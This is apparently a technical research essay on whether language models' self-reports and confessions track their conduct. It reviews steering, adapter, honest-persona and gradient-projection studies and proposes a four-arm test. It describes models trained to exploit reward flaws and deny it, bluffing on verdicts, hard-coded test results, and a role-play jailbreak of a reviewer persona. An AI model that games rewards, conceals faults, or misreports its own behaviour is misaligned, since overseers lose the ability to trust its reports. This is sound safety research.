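It isn't obvious why a model trained only to act in a certain way should be able to describe that behaviour. The simplest known mechanism is that training adds the same push to the model's activations whatever it is doing. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, shows how this can happen. In its smallest form, rank 1, these weights are two lists of numbers, A and B, which change a layer's output by

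Δh = α · (A·x) · B

where x is the layer's input and α is a fixed scale. The product A·x is a single number, so every change lies along the direction B, and the input affects only its size and sign. If that number is about the same for all inputs, the adapter adds the same vector when the model answers a questionnaire as when it does its task.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested how little a model needs in order to describe its own learned behaviour. They fine-tuned open models to prefer risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to manipulate a user into saying a secret word. The training examples contained no self-descriptions. They then asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and counted how often the answers described the learned behaviour.

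| What Bozoukov and colleagues added | Risky gambles | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One optimised steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations. Bozoukov and colleagues optimised this vector only to make the task answers in the training set more likely, but it also made the model describe itself accurately. The same vector can therefore make a model choose the gamble and call itself risk-seeking. Shared weights make this tracking possible. However, the percentages measure only the self-descriptions, not how strongly each vector changed the model's behaviour, and the single-layer figures come from the best layer for each task.

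The directions were also specific to each task. The vectors for gambling and insecure code were nearly orthogonal, and a vector from either task produced accurate self-descriptions about the other only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues found no general self-knowledge direction that a developer could strengthen to cover every kind of behaviour.

A constant push also can't represent behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances, so simple explanations of this kind have trouble with hidden triggers. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites work in which self-awareness degraded when a trigger controlled the behaviour. In the formula, A·x would be large when the trigger is present and close to zero during a questionnaire, so the self-report would stay the same. Deliberate misconduct that depends on the situation, such as cheating only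 when no one is checking, would presumably be hard to report for the same reason.

Even without a trigger, a model's self-reports may lag behind its behavior. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model learned to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. Between an early checkpoint and a later one, its task score rose only modestly, to 0.92, but its score for reporting the preferences faithfully rose sharply, to 0.83, again without any training on reports. Removing parts of the adapter had its effect five or six layers earlier in the network at the later checkpoint than at the early one. This suggests that faithful reports depend on where the model represents the preferences, as well as on whether it has learned them.

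A model can report its values accurately without inspecting the process that produces its choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews a similar experiment in which two models learned random weights for the attributes of the options they chose between. Their reports of those weights correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Untrained models couldn't guess the weights, so common sense doesn't explain the match. But the fine-tuning could have stored a fact such as "I care about price" separately from the process that produces the choices. Later training could then change the choices but not the stored fact, and the model would keep giving the same report after it had become false.

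In the same experiment, further fine-tuning on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences that the models had before any of this training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which calls untrained self-awareness unreliable, trains added weights to do the reporting. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour made them much better at it, but also shifted that behaviour. A developer who compares the new predictions with the old behaviour will therefore misjudge how well the model can predict its own behaviour.

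### Directions that move only one of the two

Steering can also make a model's conduct and self-description diverge. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured risk-taking with a card game and a game in which the player pumps up a balloon. For self-reports, they used a broad personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks.

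They added each direction to the activations, subtracted it at the same strength, and took the difference between the two results. They then divided this difference by the standard deviation they got from random directions. An effect had to exceed about 3.5 on this scale to count. The median effects were:

| Source of the direction | Effect on conduct | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
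| Instructions to take or avoid risk | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions derived from the model's own choices greatly changed its play but barely affected its questionnaire answers. Descriptions of risk-takers and personality profiles distorted its self-reports, making the model describe itself as bolder or more cautious while it played as before. Only the instructions changed both play and self-reports, and much of their effect on play came from cues such as a preference for larger numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed these cues, 32% of the effect on play remained, which was too little to distinguish from the effect of a random direction.

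It's less clear that the unmoved questionnaire answers were wrong. The own-choice directions kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. They seem to have changed how the model played one game rather than its general attitude to risk, so its answers to a questionnaire about risk in general had little reason to change. One of the two own-choice methods compared card layouts where the model would turn over many cards with layouts where it would turn over few. The resulting direction could therefore partly represent "this layout is favourable", which would lead even a perfectly cautious player to turn over more cards.

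This may also explain the apparent conflict with the result from Bozoukov and colleagues, whose vector for risky gambles changed self-descriptions completely. They obtained it by training on choices between gambles, and training can settle on any direction that makes the desired choices more likely, including one that also affects self-descriptions. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a link between behavior and self-report that is weak in the original model.

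Suppose, to simplify, that a model's conduct depends on how far its activations have moved along one direction, and its self-report on how far they have moved along a second, orthogonal direction. Harmful fine-tuning moves the activations by (0.7, 0.7), so both change equally and the report tracks the conduct. Realignment then moves them by (−0.1, −0.6), for a total of (0.6, 0.1). The model is now nearly as harmful as before but describes itself as almost harmless, much like the GPT-4.1 nano trivia model. If the original fine-tuning had moved the activations by (0.7, 0.1), it would have produced an inverted persona from the start. When the directions are orthogonal, whether the report tracks the conduct depends on the training data.

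Kocielnik and colleagues tried such combinations directly. They mixed a direction that moves conduct, B, with one that moves self-reports, S:

v = (1 − β) · B ± β · S

where β sets the share of S, and they rescaled v to a standard length. With a plus sign, conduct and self-report moved together in 91% of cases. With a minus sign they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so that a model could report more caution while it took more risks. Some models resisted this a little, and the resistance was greater when B on its own also moved the self-report in the matching direction. So there was a link between the two, but it was weak.

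These interventions were deliberate, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to move conduct and self-description in opposite directions. It might do so if the task reward favours both misconduct and making a good impression, since the same updates would then make the model's conduct worse and its self-description more flattering.

Weckauff and colleagues also found that, in the activations of their six Qwen models, the direction separating harmful from harmless answers was nearly orthogonal to the one separating the two kinds of self-assessment. They suggest this may explain the inverted personas. But the directions were just as orthogonal in the coherent-persona models, so orthogonality can't explain the difference between the groups. The measurement is also weaker evidence than steering. They averaged the activations over the words of the answer, so the self-assessment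 direction may partly reflect whether the model had just written "good" or "evil". A direction can also predict behaviour without causing it. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), a direction that predicted one trait with an R² of 0.795 had no causal effect on the behaviour.

### Asking in one conversation and acting in another

Developers who use a questionnaire to predict a model's behaviour usually ask the questions in one conversation and deploy the model in others. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested how much this separation matters. They varied the sampling settings and system prompts of 11 models, without retraining them, and checked whether each model's stated intentions or attitudes changed along with its behaviour on four tasks.

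| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between them averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, which is within the usual range for people. When they were in separate conversations, only 2 of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

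The sycophancy result shows why agreement between self-reports and behaviour within a conversation can mislead. The models gave similar questionnaire answers in both settings, but when the questionnaire was no longer in view, their behaviour changed and their answers no longer predicted it. Reading and answering questions about a policy seems to have led the models to adopt it.

In this study, self-reports came closest to tracking behaviour on honesty. On implicit bias, the link was stable but reversed, with stronger stated intentions to avoid bias going with more stereotyped answers. A developer who took those statements at face value would pick the worse settings. None of the four results involves a change in a model's values, so they show only how well self-reports follow small changes in behaviour.

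Kocielnik and colleagues then gave the models 30 different characters to play, hoping that a definite identity would restore the link. The characters made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But none of the nine models that lacked a positive link gained one, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Like the trait descriptions in the steering experiment, the characters changed how the models described themselves without changing their behavior to match.

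A confession avoids some of these problems because the model writes it after its answer, so the confession can't cause the conduct it describes, and the model can quote from the answer. Questions about motives or general aims are harder because the earlier answer may contain nothing relevant to quote. The model then has to rely on the self-description its weights produce, and in these experiments that description often did not change with its conduct.

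## Would giving the reporter its own weights solve the problem?

Most of the problems so far arise because task updates change weights the reporter also uses. Separate weights would keep the reporter stable during task training, but may leave it poorly informed, because it gets its information about what the actor was doing through the shared weights.

### What the shared weights are good for

The main argument for sharing weights is that a confessing model can attend to the activations behind its answer. A separate model can't, because it computes its own activations with different weights. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested this argument.

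But the reporter can keep this access without being the same live model. A language model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has read, so an exact copy of the actor that reads the whole transcript, including the chain of thought, reproduces the actor's activations, apart from rounding. If the actor then trains further and the copy doesn't, their activations diverge and the copy gradually loses its access.

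Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured how much this similarity matters. They trained several models to explain the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Each explainer receives a direction from inside this target model and describes the text that activates it. If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, a good description is "city names". The target never changes, so even the model that explains "itself" is a separately trained copy.

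The first score in the table below is a judge's rating of the explainers' descriptions of single features they had not trained on. The second measures how well their descriptions of whole activations predicted the target's real activity. This second test is harder and unlike the training data. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Explainer | Single features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
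| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The target's close relatives did about as well as its copy, while an unrelated model and a much larger one did clearly worse on the harder test. Part of that gap may come from mismatched internal representations, since the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 12.6 on whole activations until the researchers aligned its representations with the target's. The near ties are as useful as the gaps for designing a reporter, because they suggest that a version of the actor from another stage of training could still read the actor's activations well.

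Other tests of self-knowledge have had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. In every family tested, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour. Some of this advantage may come from the written reasoning that the explainer could see, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write any. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data about their own and each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, cites a similar negative result, in which models guessed their own sampling temperature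 (how randomly they pick tokens) no better than that of other models.

The negative results concern general facts about a model, which an outsider can learn from enough examples. A confession concerns one answer, and the activations that produced it are available, so the positive results are probably more relevant to confessions. However, none of these experiments tested confessions.

### An honest persona that is off while the model answers

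*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) gives the reporter its own weights but also lets it use the actor's. The reporter is an "honest persona" held in a LoRA adapter. The adapter is off while the main model answers the user, so the model computes exactly what it would without the adapter. A program then replaces the marker that ends the model's turn with a special marker, adds an instruction to review the answer honestly, and switches the adapter on. With the added weights, the model writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL. The program deletes the review from the conversation, so later answers can't depend on it.

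The adapter learns from written examples, without a reward. For each example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, invented a task and two system prompts, one neutral and one meant to provoke a particular fault. If the task was to review a user's essay, the biased prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. The model under audit then did the task under each prompt. Claude saw both responses and knew which was which, so it had more evidence of what the bias had changed than a single response would give. It wrote a review in the first person, with a verdict, and discarded poor examples. Dietz and colleagues collected 28,321 examples from six models, covering 11 topics that include sycophancy, reward hacking, influence seeking and invented statistics.

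Their main test used an open replication of a model that Anthropic built for auditing exercises. The replication is a Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. One flaw is that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that mention a country's population in brackets. The flaws are fictional, so an outside reader can at most notice that such a remark is odd. Half of the test responses contained an exploit.

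| Reviewer | Exploits caught | Clean responses cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploiting model, no adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter, examples from ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter, examples from the exploiting model | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Masked adapter, examples from ordinary Llama | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
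| Masked adapter, examples from the exploiting model | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

Dietz and colleagues left reward hacking, sycophancy and two related topics out of the training examples for the versions that learned from the exploiting model's own responses. The unmasked adapter still reached 96%, so honesty about seven kinds of fault carried over to one that was missing from the examples. That is much better coverage than the unrewarded question got in the two-weight example. In tests on smaller models, one exception was invented statistics, which the adapters were very bad at detecting unless they had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest the reason may be that a model that makes up a figure doesn't represent it as false.

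The jump from 0% to 96.6% overstates what inside access contributes. Ordinary Llama, which had never learned about the fictional flaws, caught nearly half of the exploits from the text alone. The remaining gap combines the effects of inside access and practice, because the adapter had practised reviewing and ordinary Llama had not. Giving ordinary Llama its own trained adapter and having it review the same responses would separate the two effects, but Dietz and colleagues don't report such a run. They also trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four instructions for each.

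The written reviews are harder to explain away, because they often named the particular flaw that a response had exploited. Even in an empty conversation, the persona listed several of its habits, such as asking users for tips when it answers in German. It couldn't have inferred these habits from the text in front of it. But according to *Introspection Adapters*, this model was trained on synthetic documents as well as demonstrations, so the persona may be recalling what it read about the flaws instead of inspecting how it produced an answer. A model that learns a trick through reward alone might have no such description to recall.

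Dietz and colleagues tried to separate inside knowledge from surface cues using a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B. They swapped the system prompts in the test examples, pairing biased prompts with unbiased responses and vice versa. The swap lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for an adapter trained and tested on Gemma's own responses. When the responses came from Qwen3-14B, about which Gemma has no inside knowledge, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Dietz and colleagues attribute those 4.5 points to surface cues and the other 4.7 to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning. The estimate is rough because it assumes that surface cues matter equally for both sets of responses. Still, the test is close to the comparison that Barak and colleagues proposed, and it suggests that inside knowledge improves accuracy by a few points, at least on tasks like these.

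The adapter also did better than a linear probe, which has the same form as the literal report head. On Qwen3-14B, the adapter was right in 93.9% of cases on topics it had trained on and 90.6% on other topics, compared with 88.2% and 81.0% for the probe.

### The protection runs one way

Let θ be the main weights and φ the adapter's. The answer depends only on θ, so training φ can't change it. Dietz and colleagues call this "zero alignment tax", because a safety team can make the persona as suspicious as it likes without making the product worse. The report depends on both sets of weights. If task training moves the main weights by ηg, the report's log-probability changes by

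Δℓ ≈ η · ⟨g, ∇_θ ℓ(θ, φ)⟩

This is the same gradient overlap as for a confession, and freezing φ doesn't make it zero.

An adapter only partly separates the reporter from the policy. It adds a correction to the main weights, θ, so the reporter still runs on a slightly altered version of them. Task training can therefore affect the report by all three routes described earlier, even if the adapter never changes.

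Comparing the masked and standard adapters in the table helps show how much the reporter needs the actor's original activations. In the standard version, the model rereads the answer with the adapter on, which slightly changes the activations. In the masked version, the adapter stays off until the report begins, so the reporter works from the actor's exact activations. This also saves computation. But the masked versions were 9 to 11 points less accurate. Dietz and colleagues suggest that an adapter that is on during the reading can learn to amplify signs of misconduct. If so, learning how to read the answer helped the reporter more than having the exact original activations, which somewhat weakens the case for sharing weights.

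The actor can also influence the reporter through the text, because the reporter reads the answer and the conversation before it. Dietz and colleagues had an automated attacker try to obtain both harmful content and a PASS. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the persona never passed a harmful answer. When the attacker also targeted the persona, it succeeded after about four attempts on average, mostly with a role-play about hypnosis. Adding a sentence to the instruction to say that a jailbreak was under way protected a Qwen model's persona through 50 attempts but didn't protect a Gemma model's. These attacks came from the user. Task training could also teach an actor to write answers that sway its reviewer, but training would favor such answers only if the reviews affected the task reward.

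Separate weights also rule out a possible benefit of sharing them. In the two-weight example, learning to admit fake word counts made the model less likely to fake them. Training an adapter that is off during the answer can't improve the actor's behavior in this way.

### Can an adapter follow an actor that keeps changing?

Dietz and colleagues trained their adapters on a finished model and didn't test what happens to an old adapter when the actor trains further. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy and colleagues came closer to testing this. They made several hundred versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit, such as adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter to make each version describe its own habit, and applied it unchanged to versions it hadn't been trained on.

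One experiment tested two behaviours that the models never admitted without an adapter: hard-coding the expected test results for impossible programming problems, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. With the adapter, the models admitted these behaviours at rates of 22% and 26% when the behaviours were added after the adapter's training, and at rates of 8% and 10% when they were already in the original model. So a fixed adapter can pick up some later changes in the actor, and it reveals new behaviours more often than old ones.

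A developer can make up for a low rate of correct descriptions by asking many times. Shenoy and colleagues did this with 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour, and got at least one correct description from 50 of them. Recognising the correct descriptions is harder, because the adapter tends to produce a false description when a model has none of the habits in the adapter's training set.

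In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński applied a ready-made introspection adapter to eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, and 59% of the adapter's responses described a behaviour that the model did not have. Success also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. When a model was trained to work French phrases into its English answers, the adapter described the habit at least once in five tries on every test prompt with one LoRA configuration, but on 10% of prompts with another. An old adapter can therefore fail even when the actor's new behaviour is of a familiar kind, and it may keep producing confident reports when it fails.

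Their own method trains a new adapter for every model, from that model and its fine-tuning data. They first average the model's activations on prompts from the data and subtract the average on ordinary prompts. The difference, v, is a direction that represents what the model learned to do on those prompts. They then train the adapter on 37 general questions, such as whether anything is unusual about how the model responds. While the model answers, they add a penalty at selected layers:

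max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

Here h is the activation at that layer, and the penalty is zero once the cosine between h and v reaches 0.2. The penalty keeps the learned behaviour active while the model describes itself. Two further terms keep the output in coherent English. Without one of them, a model with a habit of switching to French did so in 498 of 500 responses. Across the eight models, the new adapters described the right behaviour on 66% of prompts on average, compared with 39% for the ready-made adapter, and invented a behaviour in 29% of responses.

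The weights that hold the behaviour have to stay frozen during this training. When Kutsyk and Zieliński let the reporting objective update them too, the rate of correct reports fell to 7% of its previous level, because the report training degraded the behaviour itself. This should be less of a problem for confessions, because a task reward keeps maintaining the behaviour they describe.

Their most relevant experiment followed one model as it learned to answer in French whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They saved it at five points during training and scored how reliably the trigger controlled the language, from 0 (not at all) to 1. The score was 0.00 at step 10, 0.26 at step 100, at least 0.70 by step 120, and 0.96 by step 160. The reports were correct on at most 8% of prompts through step 100 and on more than 50% from step 120.

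The model had the same training data at every point, so an adapter that only summarised the data would have reported the French from the beginning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned. But Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a new adapter at each point and recalculated v from the model's current activations. No adapter had to describe any version of the actor except the one it had trained on, so the result doesn't show that an adapter can follow a changing actor. They could test this by applying the adapter from step 120 to the models from steps 10 and 160. If it still reported French at step 10, it would be repeating what it had learned in its own training.

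Even with a new adapter each time, the reports lagged behind the behaviour. At step 100 the model had begun to learn the behaviour, but the reports hardly mentioned it. The experiment covers only one behaviour in one training run. The fully trained model described that behaviour on 27% of prompts without any adapter.

Retraining the adapter at intervals looks like the practical answer. Each time, this method needs at most 200 training steps and examples of the new behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested it only on models fine-tuned on fixed datasets, not on models trained by reinforcement learning. Split Personality Training would need new reviews from an outside model that can recognise the actor's latest faults.

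### Removing the conflicting part of each update

A developer can also keep the weights shared and remove from each task update the part that would change the report. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed such a projection for networks that learn several tasks at once. They tested it on image recognition and reinforcement learning, where it made learning faster and more effective, but not on self-reports. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative. In that case, the method replaces the first gradient, g₁, with

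g₁ − (⟨g₁, g₂⟩ / ‖g₂‖²) · g₂

which is at right angles to the second gradient, g₂. In the two-weight example, the task gradient is (−1, 0), the report gradient is (0.6, 0.8), their inner product is −0.6, and the report gradient has length 1. The projected task step is

(−1, 0) + 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.64, 0.48)

The projected step's inner product with the report gradient is −0.384 + 0.384 = 0, so to first order the report doesn't change. Its inner product with the original task gradient is 0.64, compared with 1 for the unprojected step, so the task loses 36% of its first-order progress. In general, the share lost is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The loss is 1% at a cosine of −0.1 and 81% at −0.9. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projected step is zero and learning stops, which is one of the two outcomes allowed by Yu and colleagues'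 convergence theorem.

Yu and colleagues project both gradients. That would turn the report gradient into (0, 0.8), so report training would no longer discourage fake word counts. A developer who wants report training to keep discouraging them could project only the task gradient. The method also doesn't change gradients that don't conflict, so task training could still make admissions more common, including false ones.

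The projected step in the example is the same as the combined step that the task and report rewards produce once honesty has settled. Projection reaches that balance immediately, without the early loss of honesty, but it protects only the reports whose gradients the developer has measured. The unrewarded question, whether the model added the labels to mislead the judge, had the gradient (0.6, −0.075). Its inner product with the projected step is −0.384 − 0.036 = −0.42, so honesty on this question declines as fast as it did under the separate reward.

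In a model with two weights, protecting both questions would leave no direction in which the task could improve. A developer could protect many reports in a real model, but this takes a lot of computation, because each report needs a gradient with as many entries as the model has weights, and the developer has to measure it again as the model changes. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that projected steps don't follow any clear objective, and that the method works well in practice only if it projects the gradients in random order.

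Common optimisers would also undo some of the protection. Yu and colleagues pass the projected gradient to an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the change to each weight separately. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's entries, so (−0.64, 0.48) becomes a step in the direction (−1, 1), whose inner product with the report gradient is 0.2 instead of 0. The error happens to help honesty in this example, but it could reduce honesty with other numbers.

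Projection also doesn't identify which report is honest, so someone has to supply the correct report or a judge that recognises it. If the judge makes mistakes, projection protects those too. If the developer protects a general statement, such as the model's claim to be harmless, projection will help preserve that claim even after it becomes false. Reference anchoring has the same drawback.

### Reporters that task training can't reach

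The reporter is fully protected from task updates only if it runs on weights that those updates never change. One option is to have a frozen copy of the actor, saved before task training, read the trained actor's transcripts. Dietz and colleagues' experiment included such a copy, the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B from which the exploiting version was made. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean responses but missed more than half of the exploits. Training it as a reviewer would presumably have helped it catch more, but it would still have had no information about flaws that the actor learned to exploit later.

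The other candidate is a different model. It can be more capable than the actor, and a developer can retrain it without affecting the actor. But it depends on what the actor writes down, which has already become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra.

Giving the reporter its own weights solves only part of the problem. It can keep report training from changing the actor and, if the separation is complete, keep task training from changing the reporter. But it can't keep the reports accurate, because the actor still changes. If the reporter works through the actor's current weights, its reports change with them and may become more or less accurate, while a fully separate reporter can become outdated.

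| Design | What it separates | What the reporter can still use | How it can go stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, as in confessions | Rewards and credit | The activations behind the answer and whatever the current model knows | Any task update can change the report |
| Shared weights with projection | Task updates from the measured reports, to first order | The same as with shared weights | Unmeasured reports drift, and measured gradients become outdated |
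| Adapter that is off during the answer | The actor from report training, but not the reporter from task training | The actor's activations, exact or slightly altered | The main weights change under a frozen adapter, which may then invent behaviour |
| Frozen earlier copy | Actor and reporter, in both directions | The transcript, read with weights similar to the actor's | It lacks everything the actor has learned since, and the similarity fades |
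| Separate model | Actor and reporter, in both directions | The transcript only | The actor learns tricks it doesn't recognise or writes down less of its reasoning |

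## What test would show that a report is decoupled from the actor?

A model with a separate honesty reward can give accurate reports even when those reports are still coupled to the actor. In the two-weight example with λ = 6, every task update still pushed honesty on the rewarded question down, but the report reward cancelled that pressure and honesty stayed at 0.89. A test has to distinguish cancelled pressure from absent pressure, and allow for reports that should change because the conduct has changed.

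### Four arms from one starting model

The experiment independently varies whether the report earns a reward and whether task training updates the reporter's weights. All four arms start from the same model, which the developer has already fine-tuned on written examples of honest reports. In the two shared arms, that model does the tasks and reports on them. In the two separate arms, a copy of it reads the actor's transcripts and writes the reports, and task training never updates the copy.

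| | Report reward on | Report reward off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Task and report rewards update one model, as in a confession | Only the task reward updates the model |
| Separate weights | The copy trains on reports about the actor's latest transcripts | The copy stays frozen |

The developer asks for a report in every arm, because asking alone can produce part of the benefit. The developer then trains the actor on the task and measures how much accuracy each arm's reports lose. If task updates damage reports through the shared weights, the shared arm without a report reward should lose more accuracy than the frozen copy, unless the copy loses just as much because it lacks information about the actor's new behavior. If the separate reward is enough to protect a reporter that shares the actor's weights, the rewarded shared arm should lose no more accuracy than the rewarded separate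 arm.

When the weights are shared, report training can also change the actor, so arms trained for the same number of task steps may behave differently. The developer should therefore compare arms at equal levels of measured misconduct rather than at equal numbers of task steps. For the same reason, the developer should score answers about a model's general behaviour against fresh samples from the model that gave those answers, as *Strangers to Themselves* recommends.

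### Shifting the actor by a measured amount

The task reward alone has to cause the shift, and the developer needs to control how large the shift is. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses a reward that would suit this purpose. Its models judge whether a Python function has a bug. The verdict "correct" always earns b, because no test can confirm it, so a model earns b even when it calls a buggy function correct. The verdict "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails. If p is the share of the starting model's attempted counterexamples that work, the honest verdict on a buggy function earns more on average when pr/b is above 1.

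In a similar logic task, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. On the easier version, it gave the honest verdict 99% of the time before training. After 100 steps, it did so 0% of the time in every run with pr/b at 0.80, and at least 94% of the time in every run with a working checker and pr/b at 1.07 or higher. The value of pr/b in the reward therefore controls the model's conduct when the problems and amount of training are the same.

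Close to the threshold, the result depends partly on chance. Two runs at 0.93 looked alike for 30 steps but ended at 76% and 35%. A developer should choose settings well away from the threshold and record the shift that each run produces. Bluffing about logic problems is only one habit, so the developer would have to find the change in tasks that the reward never covered before calling it a shift in values.

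The developer knows the correct answer to each problem, so the reports have a ground truth. A rewarded question could be "Is the verdict you just gave right?" An unrewarded question could be "If you saw this problem ten times, how often would you give this verdict?" The developer can check the reply by sampling ten answers.

Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether the bluffing models still represented the right answer. Before training, they fitted a linear probe to the model's activations and then kept it fixed. In ten models that had learned to bluff, the probe still ranked a random pair of problems, one of each kind, correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But with its original cutoff, it now misclassified 55% to 98% of the problems the models were bluffing on. Although the probe detects facts about the problem rather than the model's conduct, a frozen report head could fail in the same way.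 The developer should therefore record how well a reporter ranks cases as well as how often its verdicts are right, because a bad cutoff is much easier to fix than missing information.

### Turning the report reward off

After the shift, the developer switches off the report reward and continues the task training. If both stopped, the weights would no longer change, so stable reports would not be evidence of decoupling. In the two-weight example, honesty on the rewarded question would fall from 0.89 to 0.50 in about 34 steps. Reports that stayed accurate through a long period of this training would be much better evidence of decoupling than reports that were accurate with the report reward still on.

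The outcome may depend on the earlier training. Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0 and then cut the ratio to 0.95. It stayed 89% to 99% honest for the next 100 steps, whereas four models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before they recovered. This experiment only reduced the reward, which was for verdicts rather than self-reports. In another version, the first phase rewarded honest verdicts at random instead of checking them. After the cut, that model was 29% honest at step 80 and 83% honest at step 100, so the conclusion drawn from a single check could have depended on its timing.

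### Old and new reporters on old and new transcripts

To tell tracking from distortion, the developer saves the reporter and a set of the actor's transcripts before and after the shift. Each saved reporter then reports on both sets. Accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of faulty transcripts where the report discloses the fault, and the share of clean ones where it reports none. A reporter that always reports a fault would score only 50%.

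The clean transcripts are necessary because a confession can be detailed and false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a false confession from a control model with no implanted quirk. The confession contained specific, misaligned-sounding goals that didn't match anything the researchers had trained into the models they were studying.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

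| Invented case | Old reporter, old actor | Old reporter, new actor | New reporter, old actor | New reporter, new actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 90% | 70% | 89% | 88% |
| Distortion | 90% | 88% | 65% | 62% |
| Harder faults | 90% | 66% | 89% | 65% |
| Accurate only about itself | 90% | 68% | 70% | 88% |

In the tracking case, the actor has learned tricks that the old reporter often misses. The new reporter detects them and can still evaluate the old transcripts.

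In the distortion case, the old reporter scores 88% on the new transcripts, so they are hardly any harder. The new reporter does badly on both sets. Of the 28 points lost between the first and last columns, 2 come from the change in conduct and 26 from the change in reporter. The two rates behind the average also show the direction of the distortion. If the new reporter admits 30% of the faults and clears 94% of the clean transcripts, which averages 62%, it is mostly concealing faults rather than inventing them.

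The case of harder faults looks almost identical in the first and last columns, with a fall from 90% to 65%. In this case, though, the new reporter is as good as the old one on both sets, so the actor's faults have probably become harder to recognise.

In the last case, each reporter is accurate about its own actor but not about the other, so it would be poor at auditing other models. It may be using its own activations, or it may be describing what it would have done regardless of the transcript.

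An old reporter that reads a new transcript computes its activations with the old weights, so it may score low because it lacks access to the new actor's activations, rather than because the actor's tricks are unfamiliar. With an adapter like the one Dietz and colleagues used, a developer can check this by running the old adapter on the actor's new main weights. This check isn't possible with confessions, because they have no separate reporter weights to transfer.

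A model may also report differently on its own transcripts than on another model's. A new reporter might describe the old actor's faults candidly and conceal its own. If the old reporter had no special access to the old actor, the results would look the same as if the new actor's faults were harder to detect. One check is to show the new reporter identical transcripts, sometimes labelled as its own and sometimes as another model's.

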